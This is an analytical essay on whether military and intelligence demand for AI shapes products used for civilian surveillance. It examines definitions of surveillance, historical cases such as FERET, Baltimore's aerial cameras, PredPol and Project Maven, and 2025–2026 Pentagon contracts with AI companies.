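# Military and national-security AI as a driver of civilian surveillance and control

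## What the concern claims and the terms it uses

Armed forces, intelligence services and police forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) from many of the same companies that sell it to hospitals, shops and city governments. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage can, with some adjustment, find them in footage from motorway cameras. Some scholars and civil-liberties groups think that, because of this overlap, security customers increasingly decide what companies build, the products end up being used to watch ordinary people, and the peaceful uses of AI suffer.

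*What is Militarisation of Tech?*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes technology companies taking on military contracts, and tools from war zones passing to police forces, public services and commercial products. The group's companion essay, *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech*, warns that "the distinction between national defence and domestic governance begins to collapse".

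Several claims run together here. Written out as an argument, they are:

1. Shaping: security agencies shape what AI companies build.
2. Monitoring: governments use what the companies build to monitor civilians.
3. Subordination: civilian uses of AI thereby lose resources, design priority or legal protection to uses for control.

It is easy to accept all of these on the strength of evidence for one. Yet each can be true while the others are false. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, a study of the branch of AI that interprets images, describe research on finding buried landmines from the air. One project films trained honeybees, which gather over traces of explosive. The military alliance NATO helped to pay for the work, so security money plausibly shaped it, but the software looks for mines and not for people. (An army could use it to clear the way for an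 advance, as Garcia and Katirai point out. That would still not be monitoring civilians.)

A government can also monitor civilians without shaping the technology it uses. For example, an advertising network tracks people across websites because advertisers pay it to. If a government later buys the records, it monitors civilians with a system that no security agency asked for, and advertisers keep using it as before.

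The word "thereby" ties subordination to the rest of the claim, but without that word, subordination could occur on its own. For example, a health ministry could lose its AI budget to an off-the-shelf police camera network that never starts working. Patients would then have lost out to control, or at least to the hope of it, even though no agency changed any product and no one was watched.

Shaping and monitoring can both be real without subordination, which is awkward for critics. For example, police orders might improve a face-matching program and the police might use it on crowds, while hospitals still get as much AI as they would have otherwise. A defence contract of any size proves at most the claim about shaping.

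### What counts as surveillance

Scholars disagree about whether the word "surveillance" should imply blame. The sociologist Gary Marx (2012) defines it neutrally in *Your Papers Please*, a chapter in a handbook edited by Kirstie Ball, Kevin Haggerty and David Lyon. At its most general, he writes, surveillance is "regard or attendance to a person", or to things presumed to be connected with a person. (Garcia and Katirai credit this definition to the editors, as "Ball et al.") Marx distinguishes half-conscious surveillance, such as noticing a smell of smoke, from strategic surveillance, where somebody sets out to gather information. On this view, whether surveillance is good or bad depends on the context. Epidemiologists also use the word neutrally when they speak of the surveillance of a disease.

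The media scholar Christian Fuchs takes the opposite view, defining surveillance as information gathering that involves actual or potential harm, coercion or domination, and that benefits some people at the expense of others. He calls gathering that aims to benefit everyone "monitoring". He worries that using one neutral word for both the care of a baby and a secret service's data-gathering makes the secret service sound ordinary.

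The choice of definition changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a city signs a contract for a thousand cameras with face recognition. On Marx's definition, the contract and proof that the cameras run are enough to show surveillance. On Fuchs's, one would also have to show harm, the threat of it, or the unequal power behind it. This standard is less strict than it sounds, because potential harm is enough to meet it, and Fuchs's own examples include supermarket loyalty cards, market research and bystanders' videos of police violence. A drawback of including harm in the definition is that anyone who shows that AI serves surveillance has also shown, by definition, that it serves domination, which establishes much of the subordination premise without separate evidence.

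Garcia and Katirai's own count illustrates the problem. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44% had military ties (136) or surveillance ties (70). They side with Fuchs on the definition, but they labelled sponsors as surveillance-related if their products go toward "monitoring, data collection, and observation of populations or individuals", which is close to the neutral definition. A second author reviewed each surveillance label for consistency, but the count still doesn't prove that all 70 sponsors are involved in coercion.

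Defining surveillance by its purpose avoids most of these problems. *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) describes it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the sake of influence, management, protection or direction. Fuchs fairly objects that this wording can be read neutrally or negatively, but that openness is useful in a factual inquiry. A slightly narrower definition suits the argument best: surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to influence, manage or act against them. This excludes pure protection, such as a heart patient's monitor, and leaves open whether any given instance is justified.

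### Mass surveillance, control and who does the watching

Mass surveillance covers a whole population or large group without individual suspicion, while targeted surveillance starts from a suspect. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also separates the two by prior suspicion in *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), but notes that the distinction is complicated because an intelligence agency can collect and filter data before picking its targets.

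David Anderson, the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, argued in a 2016 report, which FRA quotes, that bulk collection is not mass surveillance because any decent legal system limits access to the stored data. A factsheet that FRA prepared with the European Court of Human Rights uses "mass surveillance" for the large-scale collection itself. The disagreement is about whether surveillance starts when data is collected or when someone examines it. Anderson's argument depends on the limits working, and it is strongest where officials examine files one at a time.

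The phrase is especially important in the United States, where few laws restrict what the government can do with AI, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported. A contract that forbids "mass domestic surveillance" may therefore be the main limit, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in dispute over such a clause, among other points, in 2026. The US government does not apply the phrase to personal data it buys from companies, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, or to foreign-intelligence programmes that incidentally collect Americans' messages, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Under the definition above, either could qualify if agencies analyse the data to manage or act against people.

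Control is the use of surveillance to restrict, deter or direct what people do. Marx breaks a surveillance operation into seven stages: choosing a tool, choosing subjects, collecting data, processing it, interpreting it, acting on it, and deciding what happens to it afterwards. Control mostly begins at the acting stage. A government may collect and process a great deal of data and never act on it, because of the law or incompetence. The boundary between surveillance and control is not perfectly sharp, since people who know about a camera may change their behaviour before anyone acts on the footage. Function creep, the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it, happens at the last stage.

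Which body carries out the surveillance also matters. Armed forces fight or deter mostly foreign opponents. Intelligence agencies gather secret information, much of it abroad. Police investigate crime at home, and border agencies decide who may enter or stay. National-security use means use by armed forces, intelligence agencies or other bodies acting under a defence or security mandate. This excludes ordinary policing and a shop's collection of data on its customers. China's "public security" agencies, despite the name, are civilian police.

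Agencies do cross these lines. The FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, has searched databases that include communications from the foreign-intelligence programmes of the National Security Agency, a part of the Defense Department. During the Vietnam War, the US Army itself surveilled civilians without AI, running some 1,500 agents at home and keeping files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security.

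### How the systems work

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes three steps in facial recognition. The software detects a face in an image, converts its features into a mathematical representation, or "template", and compares that template with one or more stored templates, producing a similarity score for each pair.

Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is a one-to-one comparison, while a police search is one-to-many because it compares a single face with a whole database. NPL (2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes the two settings that govern such a search: how many candidates to return, and the threshold score a face must reach to make the list. A low threshold fills the list with strangers, but a high one may exclude the right person. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If one comparison in 100,000 wrongly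 clears the threshold, a search of a million faces turns up about ten wrong people. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) found that differences between demographic groups in the rate of missed matches are extremely small when both images are good, but can become significant with poorer images, such as many stills from street cameras.

Data fusion means joining records from separate sources into one profile of a person. The older method looks for a shared identifier. If the same phone number appears in a visa file, a car registration and an advertising company's location log, the software links all three, and an analyst can see where the visa holder drives and sleeps. Just Security reports that US immigration officers have used a tool from the software company Palantir to link government and commercial records in this way. The method cannot link records that share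 no identifier, such as a pseudonymous forum post and its author's visa file.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, remove much of that limit. They can read free text, extract facts from it, summarise thousands of documents and search by meaning instead of exact words. An analyst could ask who is organising a protest and get the name of someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

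Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured one version of this ability. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave a description of each person to a model that could search the web. It identified 226 of them correctly (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. These people had not been hiding, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The model used clues that a skilled investigator would also have found, but it did the work for much less money. At those rates a million profiles would cost a few million dollars, so it becomes affordable to investigate large numbers of people in a way once reserved for important targets. This makes Anderson's distinction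 between holding data and looking at it less important.

The models also fabricate information, and some of their errors are impossible to detect. Just Security notes that if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack.

### Two hard cases

For example, a city's transport department might install a camera to manage traffic, and police might search its records two years later for a suspect's car. If the camera only counts vehicles, it gathers no information about people, so it is not surveillance and would be of little use to the police. If it reads number plates so that the city can issue fines, it is both surveillance and control from the first day. (Fuchs also lists speed cameras as surveillance, because state power backs them.) The police search of those records is then function creep. It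 is targeted, since the detectives have a suspect, though it draws on records of everyone who drove past. The monitoring premise is true here. The shaping premise is false if transport officials wrote the specification, and subordination is undecided, because traffic may flow as well as it did before.

Real systems are harder to classify. Privacy International gives the example of Belgrade's Safe City project, which has over 1,000 cameras that can recognise faces and number plates. Its stated purposes were public safety and traffic management, but the system can also support police and national-security operations. Managing traffic doesn't require face recognition, so it matters who asked for that feature and when. If the police asked for it at the outset, their later use of it is not function creep. The example also shows what the cameras could do for security agencies, but not how those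 agencies have used them.

Satellite images are harder to classify. The aerospace company Airbus sells pictures from its Pléiades satellites on request. Privacy International describes human-rights investigators using commercial satellite data to document the destruction of Rohingya villages in Myanmar, and cites reports that Russian front companies bought Pléiades images for attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. A relief agency could use the same kind of picture to find which roads are open after a flood. Fuchs classifies by the social relation rather than the instrument, so an identical image is monitoring for the relief agency and surveillance for the army, and the satellite cannot be classified without knowing the customer.

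Neither use is clearly surveillance if surveillance is defined by its purpose. A picture of a power station is information about a place. Bombing the station is a grave harm, but a different one from watching people. The images become surveillance when analysts use a series of them to follow particular vehicles or households. Until then, the satellite is a dual-use technology, meaning one that serves both military and civilian purposes, and counting every such product as evidence of monitoring would greatly overstate the amount of monitoring.

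### What would show that security demand is the cause

Ties between AI companies and security agencies are easy to find. Garcia and Katirai state that their figures show correlation and cannot establish causation. They also did not record the size of the sponsors, so a large company with one small defence contract counts as much toward the 44% as the arms maker Lockheed Martin. To call security agencies a driver of AI, one would want evidence on timing, money, whether the product changed, and what happens where there is no security demand.

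For demand to have driven the change, it must have come first. The conference record doesn't support that account very well. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 78% of the small pool of sponsors at the largest of the three conferences had military ties. As the field grew, the number of military sponsors rose, but the number of sponsors with no known military ties rose faster. Surveillance companies were almost absent from the record until about 2014, when deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had made face recognition much more accurate. That sequence is at least as consistent with the technology improving first and buyers coming afterwards.

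The larger a contract is relative to a company's revenue, the more it can influence what the company builds. A contract worth one percent of revenue is a weak reason to redesign anything, but the same sum might determine every design decision at a start-up with no other customers.

Procurement pull is the influence of a buyer's requirements on what a supplier builds. It should leave evidence, such as a written specification, a new feature or a new set of training images. An agency that buys what shops already buy is only a customer and exerts no such pull. Face recognition is a fairly clear test case because phone makers want reliable one-to-one matching at arm's length. A company that concentrates on searching huge databases with blurred images of people who have not agreed to pose is probably responding to other buyers, though these could be casinos or chains of shops.

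Evidence from a comparison case is the most valuable kind and the hardest to get. A company might win a police contract, receive a lot of money and then add a feature it was going to build anyway. Ruling that out requires a comparison with similar companies that had no contract, or with similar cities that had no demand. The studies of Chinese surveillance contracts are important because they provide this kind of evidence. Testing for subordination requires a different comparison, between the AI that hospitals and schools have and the AI they would have had if the security agencies had bought nothing.

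## How surveillance technology moves between war and civilian life

Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* describes military technology "seeping into our daily lives", but it reports movement in both directions. Palantir, known for its intelligence and military work, now handles patient data for the UK health service, while Meta develops open-source AI tools for US security purposes. A word like "seeping" combines several ideas, and we first need to separate them to find out whether a technology's military past makes any difference to civilians.

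A technology can be dual-use even if it has never passed between military and civilian users. Spin-off is the movement of a technology from military to civilian use. For example, the US military built the satellite navigation system GPS for its own forces, and motorists now depend on it. Spin-on is movement in the other direction, as when armed forces run AI on graphics processors that chip makers designed for video games.

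Function creep is a change of purpose and need not involve the military, as when police search traffic camera records. The boomerang effect is the return home of methods of control first used on foreign populations. Some spin-offs, such as GPS, fall outside this definition because they were never used to control people abroad. The boomerang effect also includes cases that spin-off does not, because what returns may be a filing system or a way of thinking rather than a machine.

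### The boomerang argument

Hannah Arendt gave the idea its classic form in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). European empires had governed their colonies by decree, through officials who did not answer to the people they ruled, and had used race to justify this. Arendt argued that this experience helped prepare Europe for totalitarian government. In a 1976 lecture in Paris, Michel Foucault made the related argument that techniques of colonial rule had come back to the West, which then practised a sort of internal colonialism on its own people. Both were interpreting history, and neither explained in much detail how methods used in the colonies reached police forces at home.

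In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall try to explain how methods of control used abroad return home. A government that intervenes abroad faces weaker limits there than at home, because the people it wants to control cannot vote it out and have few rights in its courts, so it can experiment. The soldiers and officials who do the work become skilled at watching people and suppressing resistance, and some of them come to see this as normal. Later they take jobs that use those skills in police forces, intelligence agencies and contractors, or they start companies, and the institutions they join change as a result. The equipment comes back too, and police departments can buy it without paying to develop it. The war also shifts money and authority to the central government, which leaves cities and states less able to object. These changes make control at home easier and less expensive,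 so governments tend to do more of it.

The career of Ralph Van Deman, a US Army officer, closely follows these steps. In the occupied Philippines after 1898, he compiled files on prominent Filipinos' finances, families and political ties. He returned in 1902 and lobbied for a permanent army intelligence organisation. The army created one in May 1917 and put him in charge. It worked with a league of private volunteers to investigate suspected German sympathisers and opponents of the war.

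He clearly brought his skills home from the Philippines, but for most of those fifteen years hardly anyone in the army wanted them. The country's entry into the First World War, a month before the unit was created, presumably changed their minds. Fear of German agents might well have led to domestic spying even without the Philippine precedent, which probably affected how the spying worked more than whether it happened.

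Coyne and Hall write that their cases of surveillance, police militarisation, drones and torture are "not intended to be theory testing". They chose threats of current interest that can be traced back to an intervention, which excludes methods that stayed abroad. King Leopold of Belgium's regime in the Congo, for example, ruled by mutilation and murder, but nobody brought those methods back to Brussels, where they would have been impossible to hide. Some methods that were brought home also met resistance. In 1929 the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, shut the code-breaking office that had begun under Van Deman, though the army set up a successor within about a year.

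Coyne and Hall also argue that economists focus too much on the size of a government's budget and too little on the government's scope, meaning the range of things it does to people. This is reasonable, since a government can become more intrusive without spending more. But relying on scope makes their theory hard to refute, because there is no agreed way to measure scope.

Researchers can still test individual cases. To support the boomerang claim, a case should meet three conditions: a government used the method on foreigners first, identifiable people or equipment brought it home, and civilian research would not have produced it at around the same time. Many popular examples fail the third condition.

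### Face recognition and the FERET programme

In September 1993 the US Defense Department launched the Face Recognition Technology programme, or FERET. The department's counterdrug technology office sponsored it, and the Army Research Laboratory ran the technical side. The programme ended in 1998 and cost a little over $6.5 million, according to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

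The sponsors had policing in mind from the beginning. In the army laboratory's own report, *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) list intended uses that include searching books of mug shots, watching airports and border crossings for particular people, and logging a person's repeated appearances in surveillance video. They also foresaw cash machines that check a customer's face, and searches for people who hold several driving licences or make several welfare claims. Law-enforcement and defence staff jointly judged the 24 research proposals, five of which won contracts.

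FERET's main contribution was a fair test of face recognition programs. Before 1993, researchers mostly tested their programs on their own photographs. Many reported success rates above 95%, but usually on fewer than 50 people, and nobody could tell whose program was better. The FERET team photographed 1,199 people, some of them again more than two years later, so researchers could study for the first time how a year of ageing or a new haircut affects recognition. The team gave researchers part of the collection and withheld the rest for testing, so that no one could tune a program to the test images. In the final round, in September 1996, each program compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, or more than 12 million pairs.

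NIST's history, written with open pride in the programme, credits FERET algorithms with forming "the foundation of today's commercial systems", where "today" seems to mean about the year 2000. The timing is consistent with this claim. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*, face recognition existed mainly as prototypes in universities and laboratories when FERET ended, and companies were selling it by 2000. However, NIST's *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report* attributes many of the technical advances after FERET, and a large fall in prices, to competition in the open market. Deep learning has since replaced the algorithms of the 1990s, but the practice of testing everyone's programs on the same hidden images has lasted.

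This is a spin-off, and it supports the claim that security agencies shape AI, because both scenarios FERET concentrated on were one-to-many searches, which police forces need but cash machines do not. It is not a boomerang, because no army had tried the method on a foreign population. The article *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* connects FERET with the war on drugs, which police fought largely at home.

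Face recognition would likely have appeared even without the Pentagon. Phillips and colleagues note that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had some 7,500 face images, and that groups at Rutgers and the University of Southern California had smaller collections. Without FERET, the technology would probably have reached the market somewhat later, with worse evidence about which products worked.

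### From Fallujah to Baltimore

The people who plant a roadside bomb have usually left by the time it explodes. US forces in Iraq tried to find them by flying a camera plane in circles over a whole town and keeping the recording. After an explosion, analysts could play the recording backwards to see which vehicle had stopped at the site and where it had come from. Defense Media Network describes analysts using this kind of system to trace bomb makers to their stores of explosives.

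One of the first such systems was Angel Fire, which supported the US Marines in Fallujah. Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, states that its founder, Ross McNutt, and his team designed and built it, but Eglin Air Force Base's *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* gives the main credit to engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory. McNutt turned the idea into a business, and in 2016 his company began flying over Baltimore for the city's police. The public was not told, and the flights stopped after journalists revealed them.

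They returned in 2020, this time openly, as a six-month trial. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the programme, describes how it worked. The cameras took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles, and were meant to cover around 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, a limit set by the contract rather than the technology. When police asked for help with a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the company's analysts tracked the dots to and from the scene, and sometimes also tracked people they had met.

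The dots alone did not show who people were, so analysts looked for the moment when a dot passed one of Baltimore's existing street cameras or number-plate readers, which could identify the person. This took 15 to 25 analysts in two shifts a day. Software that followed the dots automatically would remove much of that labour, and with it a practical limit on how many people the police could trace.

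The programme's written limits did not hold well. The police had said they would keep unanalysed images for 45 days. According to the Fourth Circuit, auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that for the first three months the programme kept everything indefinitely. Even after that, a single police request on a given day preserved the whole day's images, and nothing stopped the police from using them again in another case. Keeping data too long makes function creep possible, though it isn't yet function creep because the purpose has not changed. The auditors also found that in one investigation analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went.

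The results were modest. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) estimated that the flights may have helped to solve 11 additional serious crimes. The planes produced evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with, partly because they did not fly at night and partly because the trial began with one plane instead of three and the third never flew. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher where there was aerial evidence.

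RAND drew no conclusion about overall effectiveness, because the flights might have shifted crime to nighttime or drawn detectives away from other cases. If the trial cost the $3.7 million that the police first requested, each additional solved crime cost about $335,000, though flying fewer planes may have reduced the cost. A private foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for the flights instead of the city, and also funded RAND's evaluation.

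Local activists sued before the first plane took off. The trial judge refused to block the programme, reasoning that it showed only anonymous dots and could not follow anyone overnight. In June 2021 the full appeals court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 7, the ABA Journal reported. The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's locations. Following a suspect for an afternoon is ordinary police work, but a stored record of everyone's movements lets police retrace the movements of someone nobody suspected at the time. The majority also rejected the argument that the dots were anonymous, noting that most people begin and end the day at home and citing a study of about 1.5 million phone users in which four random points were enough to single out 95% of them. The court held that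 using the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

By then the planes had been on the ground for nearly eight months. The trial's results were mixed, a new mayor opposed the flights, and the city had ended the contract in February. The judges could still affect only police access to the remaining 14.2% of the images and any attempt to restart the programme. Asked whether it might return, the city's lawyer had answered, "Not under this Mayor." The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020), a survey of almost 850 residents, found some support for the flights, so public hostility doesn't fully explain why they ended either.

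Of the cases here, Baltimore fits the boomerang claim best. The military first used the technique on a foreign population, and we know which person and company brought it home. Civilian research would probably not have produced it in those years. Mapmakers and farmers buy aerial photographs, but it is hard to think of a business that needs a picture of an entire city every second for hours, and even Baltimore received its flights as a gift. The system was available because the military had developed it, but the city's violent crime is enough to explain why people in Baltimore wanted it. The program was also fairly easy to stop once people knew about it.

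### The army's part in predictive policing

Predictive policing software estimates where crimes will happen, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. One of the best-known programs, PredPol, grew out of work by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, the mathematician George Mohler and others, centred on the University of California, Los Angeles. The US Army Research Office and the civilian National Science Foundation helped fund the group's research.

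The method came from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and burglary behaves in a similar way, because burglars often go back to the same street. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler and colleagues wrote the expected rate of burglary at a place x and time t roughly as:

λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here μ(x) is the usual burglary rate at that place. The sum runs over earlier burglaries, and each adds an amount g that is smaller the farther away and longer ago the burglary was. Suppose a street normally has one burglary every hundred days, and a nearby break-in temporarily raises the expected rate to three. The street's risk has tripled, so it moves up the list of places to patrol.

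Members of the group fitted the same kind of model to civilian deaths in Iraq, which suggests what the army hoped to gain. But they developed the burglary model on records from Los Angeles, with mathematics borrowed from seismologists, so it did not originate in military use. In 2004 the British criminologists Kate Bowers, Shane Johnson and Ken Pease independently published a method for mapping future burglaries from recent ones, based on the same observation about repeat offending. Army money may have improved the mathematics and helped PredPol to get started, but police forces would very likely have had forecasting maps without it.

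PredPol is also a weak example of surveillance. It used the type, place and time of reported crimes and did not need information about named individuals, although it did direct officers to particular streets, where they would watch whoever was there. Its military connection did not stop cities from abandoning it. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in April 2020, citing their budget, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing two months later.

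### Civilian data in military systems

Commercial AI has since become advanced enough that much of the technology now moves from civilian to military use. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, is a prominent case of this spin-on. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) focuses on the personal data contained in the software, which is less visible than the software itself.

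Their subject is foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and image generators. Companies train these on enormous collections of text and pictures, which include personal information that they have copied from the web or bought from data brokers. Armed forces are adapting the same models for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. Since nobody has a reliable way to keep personal information from coming out of a trained model, Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that such models form a link between commercial personal data and military target lists. They think that policymakers have missed this because they worry too much about AI helping someone to build a biological or nuclear weapon. (Policy documents often use "dual use" with such weapons in mind, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues mean civilian and military use in general.)

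Some of this is well documented, including the presence of personal data in training sets. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite published attacks that recovered training data from a model using only its answers, and research showing that attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can expose that record.

Their evidence of military use was thinner, and part of it was sales material, which does not show that the military deployed the products. Microsoft had suggested that pictures from the image generator DALL-E could help train Pentagon systems to recognise things on a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised a product that wrote targeting reports from public sources. Later events have largely supplied the missing evidence. By 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about the terms on which the military would use Anthropic's models, and no longer about whether it would use them.

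The link between commercial models' training data and military target lists remains an inference. Khlaaf and colleagues ran no experiment and give no case in which a fact about a civilian passed from that training data into a target file. Their closest precedent is the Israeli systems Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza but, as they acknowledge, are not foundation models. The precedent shows that an army will use personal data to select people for attack, and that it can do so with its own data and without a foundation model.

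The data inside the model may not be the main danger, because what a model has memorised about an ordinary person is likely to be patchy and out of date. An intelligence agency that wants to know where somebody sleeps will do better with phone records. In one of Khlaaf and colleagues' own examples, someone connected smart glasses to a face-search service, which found web pages showing a stranger's face. A language model then worked out the stranger's name and job from those pages, without relying on memorised data about them. The model in Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News experiment could also search the web, so its success did not depend on memory alone.

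If surveillance depends more on a model's ability to analyze records it is given than on its recall of training data, then removing personal data from training sets, one of the paper's main recommendations, would leave most of the capability in place. It would still protect customers by reducing leaks of data such as medical records, but an agency could give those records to the finished model. Restricting the transfer of personal data to third parties for intelligence purposes, which Khlaaf and colleagues recommend near the end, would do more to prevent this.

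## How defence and intelligence buyers shape AI products

Security agencies can influence AI long before they buy a finished product. They pay for research, invest in young companies, commission special versions of existing models and set security conditions for suppliers. Companies have also rewritten their rules, partly to sell to these agencies. Some of this influence reaches products that everyone uses, while the rest affects only what the military receives.

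### Grants and early investment

Apple's voice assistant, Siri, grew out of a 2002 programme meant to streamline military decision-making, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from a policy institute at New York University. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid the research institute SRI International and others to build a software assistant that could organise an officer's schedule and documents and learn from its user. SRI later set up a company to sell a civilian version, and Apple bought the company in 2010. DARPA's funding clearly shaped the technology, but an assistant used for everyday tasks such as setting timers is of little use for controlling people.

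Toh and Ayoub make a similar claim about Google. They write that research funded to help intelligence agencies organise internet data led to the methods of ranking pages and tracking users that underpin its search engine. This case is weaker because the project had several funders. When Google's founders described their search engine in 1998, they named the civilian National Science Foundation as its main supporter, with DARPA and the space agency NASA also contributing, so it is hard to tell what any one funder's money contributed. Garcia and Katirai, who don't play down military influence, accept that private interests have since overtaken the military as the main force behind AI research.

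Investment can work faster than grants. In 1999 the CIA helped found In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that takes small stakes in start-ups whose products intelligence agencies might use. Its best-known investment is Palantir. Toh and Ayoub recount that after the attacks of September 2001, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, wondered whether its fraud-detection software could also find terrorists. He started Palantir with a law-school classmate, Alex Karp, and several others. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million, while Thiel and his investment fund put in about $30 million.

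In-Q-Tel's more important contribution was arranging for intelligence analysts to try the software on their own problems. Palantir's engineers revised it in response over about three years. Much of the analysts' work was connecting records held in different places, and Palantir still specialises in this data fusion. The $2 million had a large influence because Palantir had hardly any other customers. Thiel had already decided to sell to security agencies, though, so In-Q-Tel probably affected the product's design more than whether it was built.

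### Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to have software search the footage first. People label objects in thousands of frames, and a model trained on those labels marks similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. Google, Palantir and other companies worked on the pilot.

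Google's part in it caused an outcry when it became public in 2018. Garcia and Katirai cite leaked emails in which people at the company discussed how to hide its role. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, a US privacy group.

Project Maven continued without Google. It now has its own long-term line in the defence budget, and its software draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors as well as video. Palantir is the lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, which combines these sources and helps commanders choose targets. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to raise spending on this system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. The system also includes Anthropic's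 model Claude, and US forces have used it to produce target recommendations in Iran, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

Maven is a good example of procurement pull because it needed training data that commercial customers had little reason to produce. Since 2021 the Army has paid Scale AI more than $100 million to label data. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, gave a smaller firm, Enabled Intelligence, a contract worth up to $700 million. The work includes turning stored satellite and drone footage into training data for Maven. Sums like these can support a whole line of business. Garcia and Katirai found that 79% of the data collection and labelling firms among the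 conference sponsors they studied had military or surveillance ties, mainly through contracts with defence and law-enforcement agencies.

A model trained to recognise tanks from the air is of little direct use to a city police force. Project Maven is evidence of a military customer shaping a military product. It affects civilians mostly through the companies involved, which can sell what they have learned to other customers.

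### Custom models and the 2025 contracts

Fortune (2024) reported that as late as November 2024 the military's work with chatbots was still mostly small projects and tests, and much AI work in the Pentagon was office routine such as sorting data. But companies were already adapting their models. That autumn Meta opened its Llama models to US national-security agencies and their contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes how Scale AI then fine-tuned one of them into a version called Defense Llama. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples chosen for a particular purpose. It costs very little compared with building the model, so even a fairly small customer can get its own version.

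In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Few details were public until journalists sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer working relationship than a software sale. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They could receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of their most advanced models.

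It could also give them benchmark datasets, sets of test problems used to score a model. Developers tend to improve whatever they measure. Much of the face-recognition programme FERET's influence in the 1990s came from a shared test, and a military benchmark could steer a laboratory in the same way at very little cost. Whether any company has changed a general-purpose model because of such a benchmark isn't public.

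An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI to place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts support her claim of close collaboration, but whether it involved such systems is harder to judge because the government redacted its descriptions of the products it later added to the list.

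The most specific request for a product change is also the most disputed. Chatbots normally refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb, which is a nuisance for a soldier whose job is to study bombs. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the released papers seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the department had proposed this wording in a draft, but that the company had rejected it and the final contract left it out. Even by that account, the Pentagon asked for the change. There is also some evidence that the clause was in the signed contract. The journalists had asked only for final documents, none of the ones they received was marked "draft", and a government lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version before withdrawing the confirmation within hours.

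In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for US national-security customers and said these versions refused less often when handling classified material. They are separate from the version the public uses, so a customer can influence what an AI company builds without changing the civilian product.

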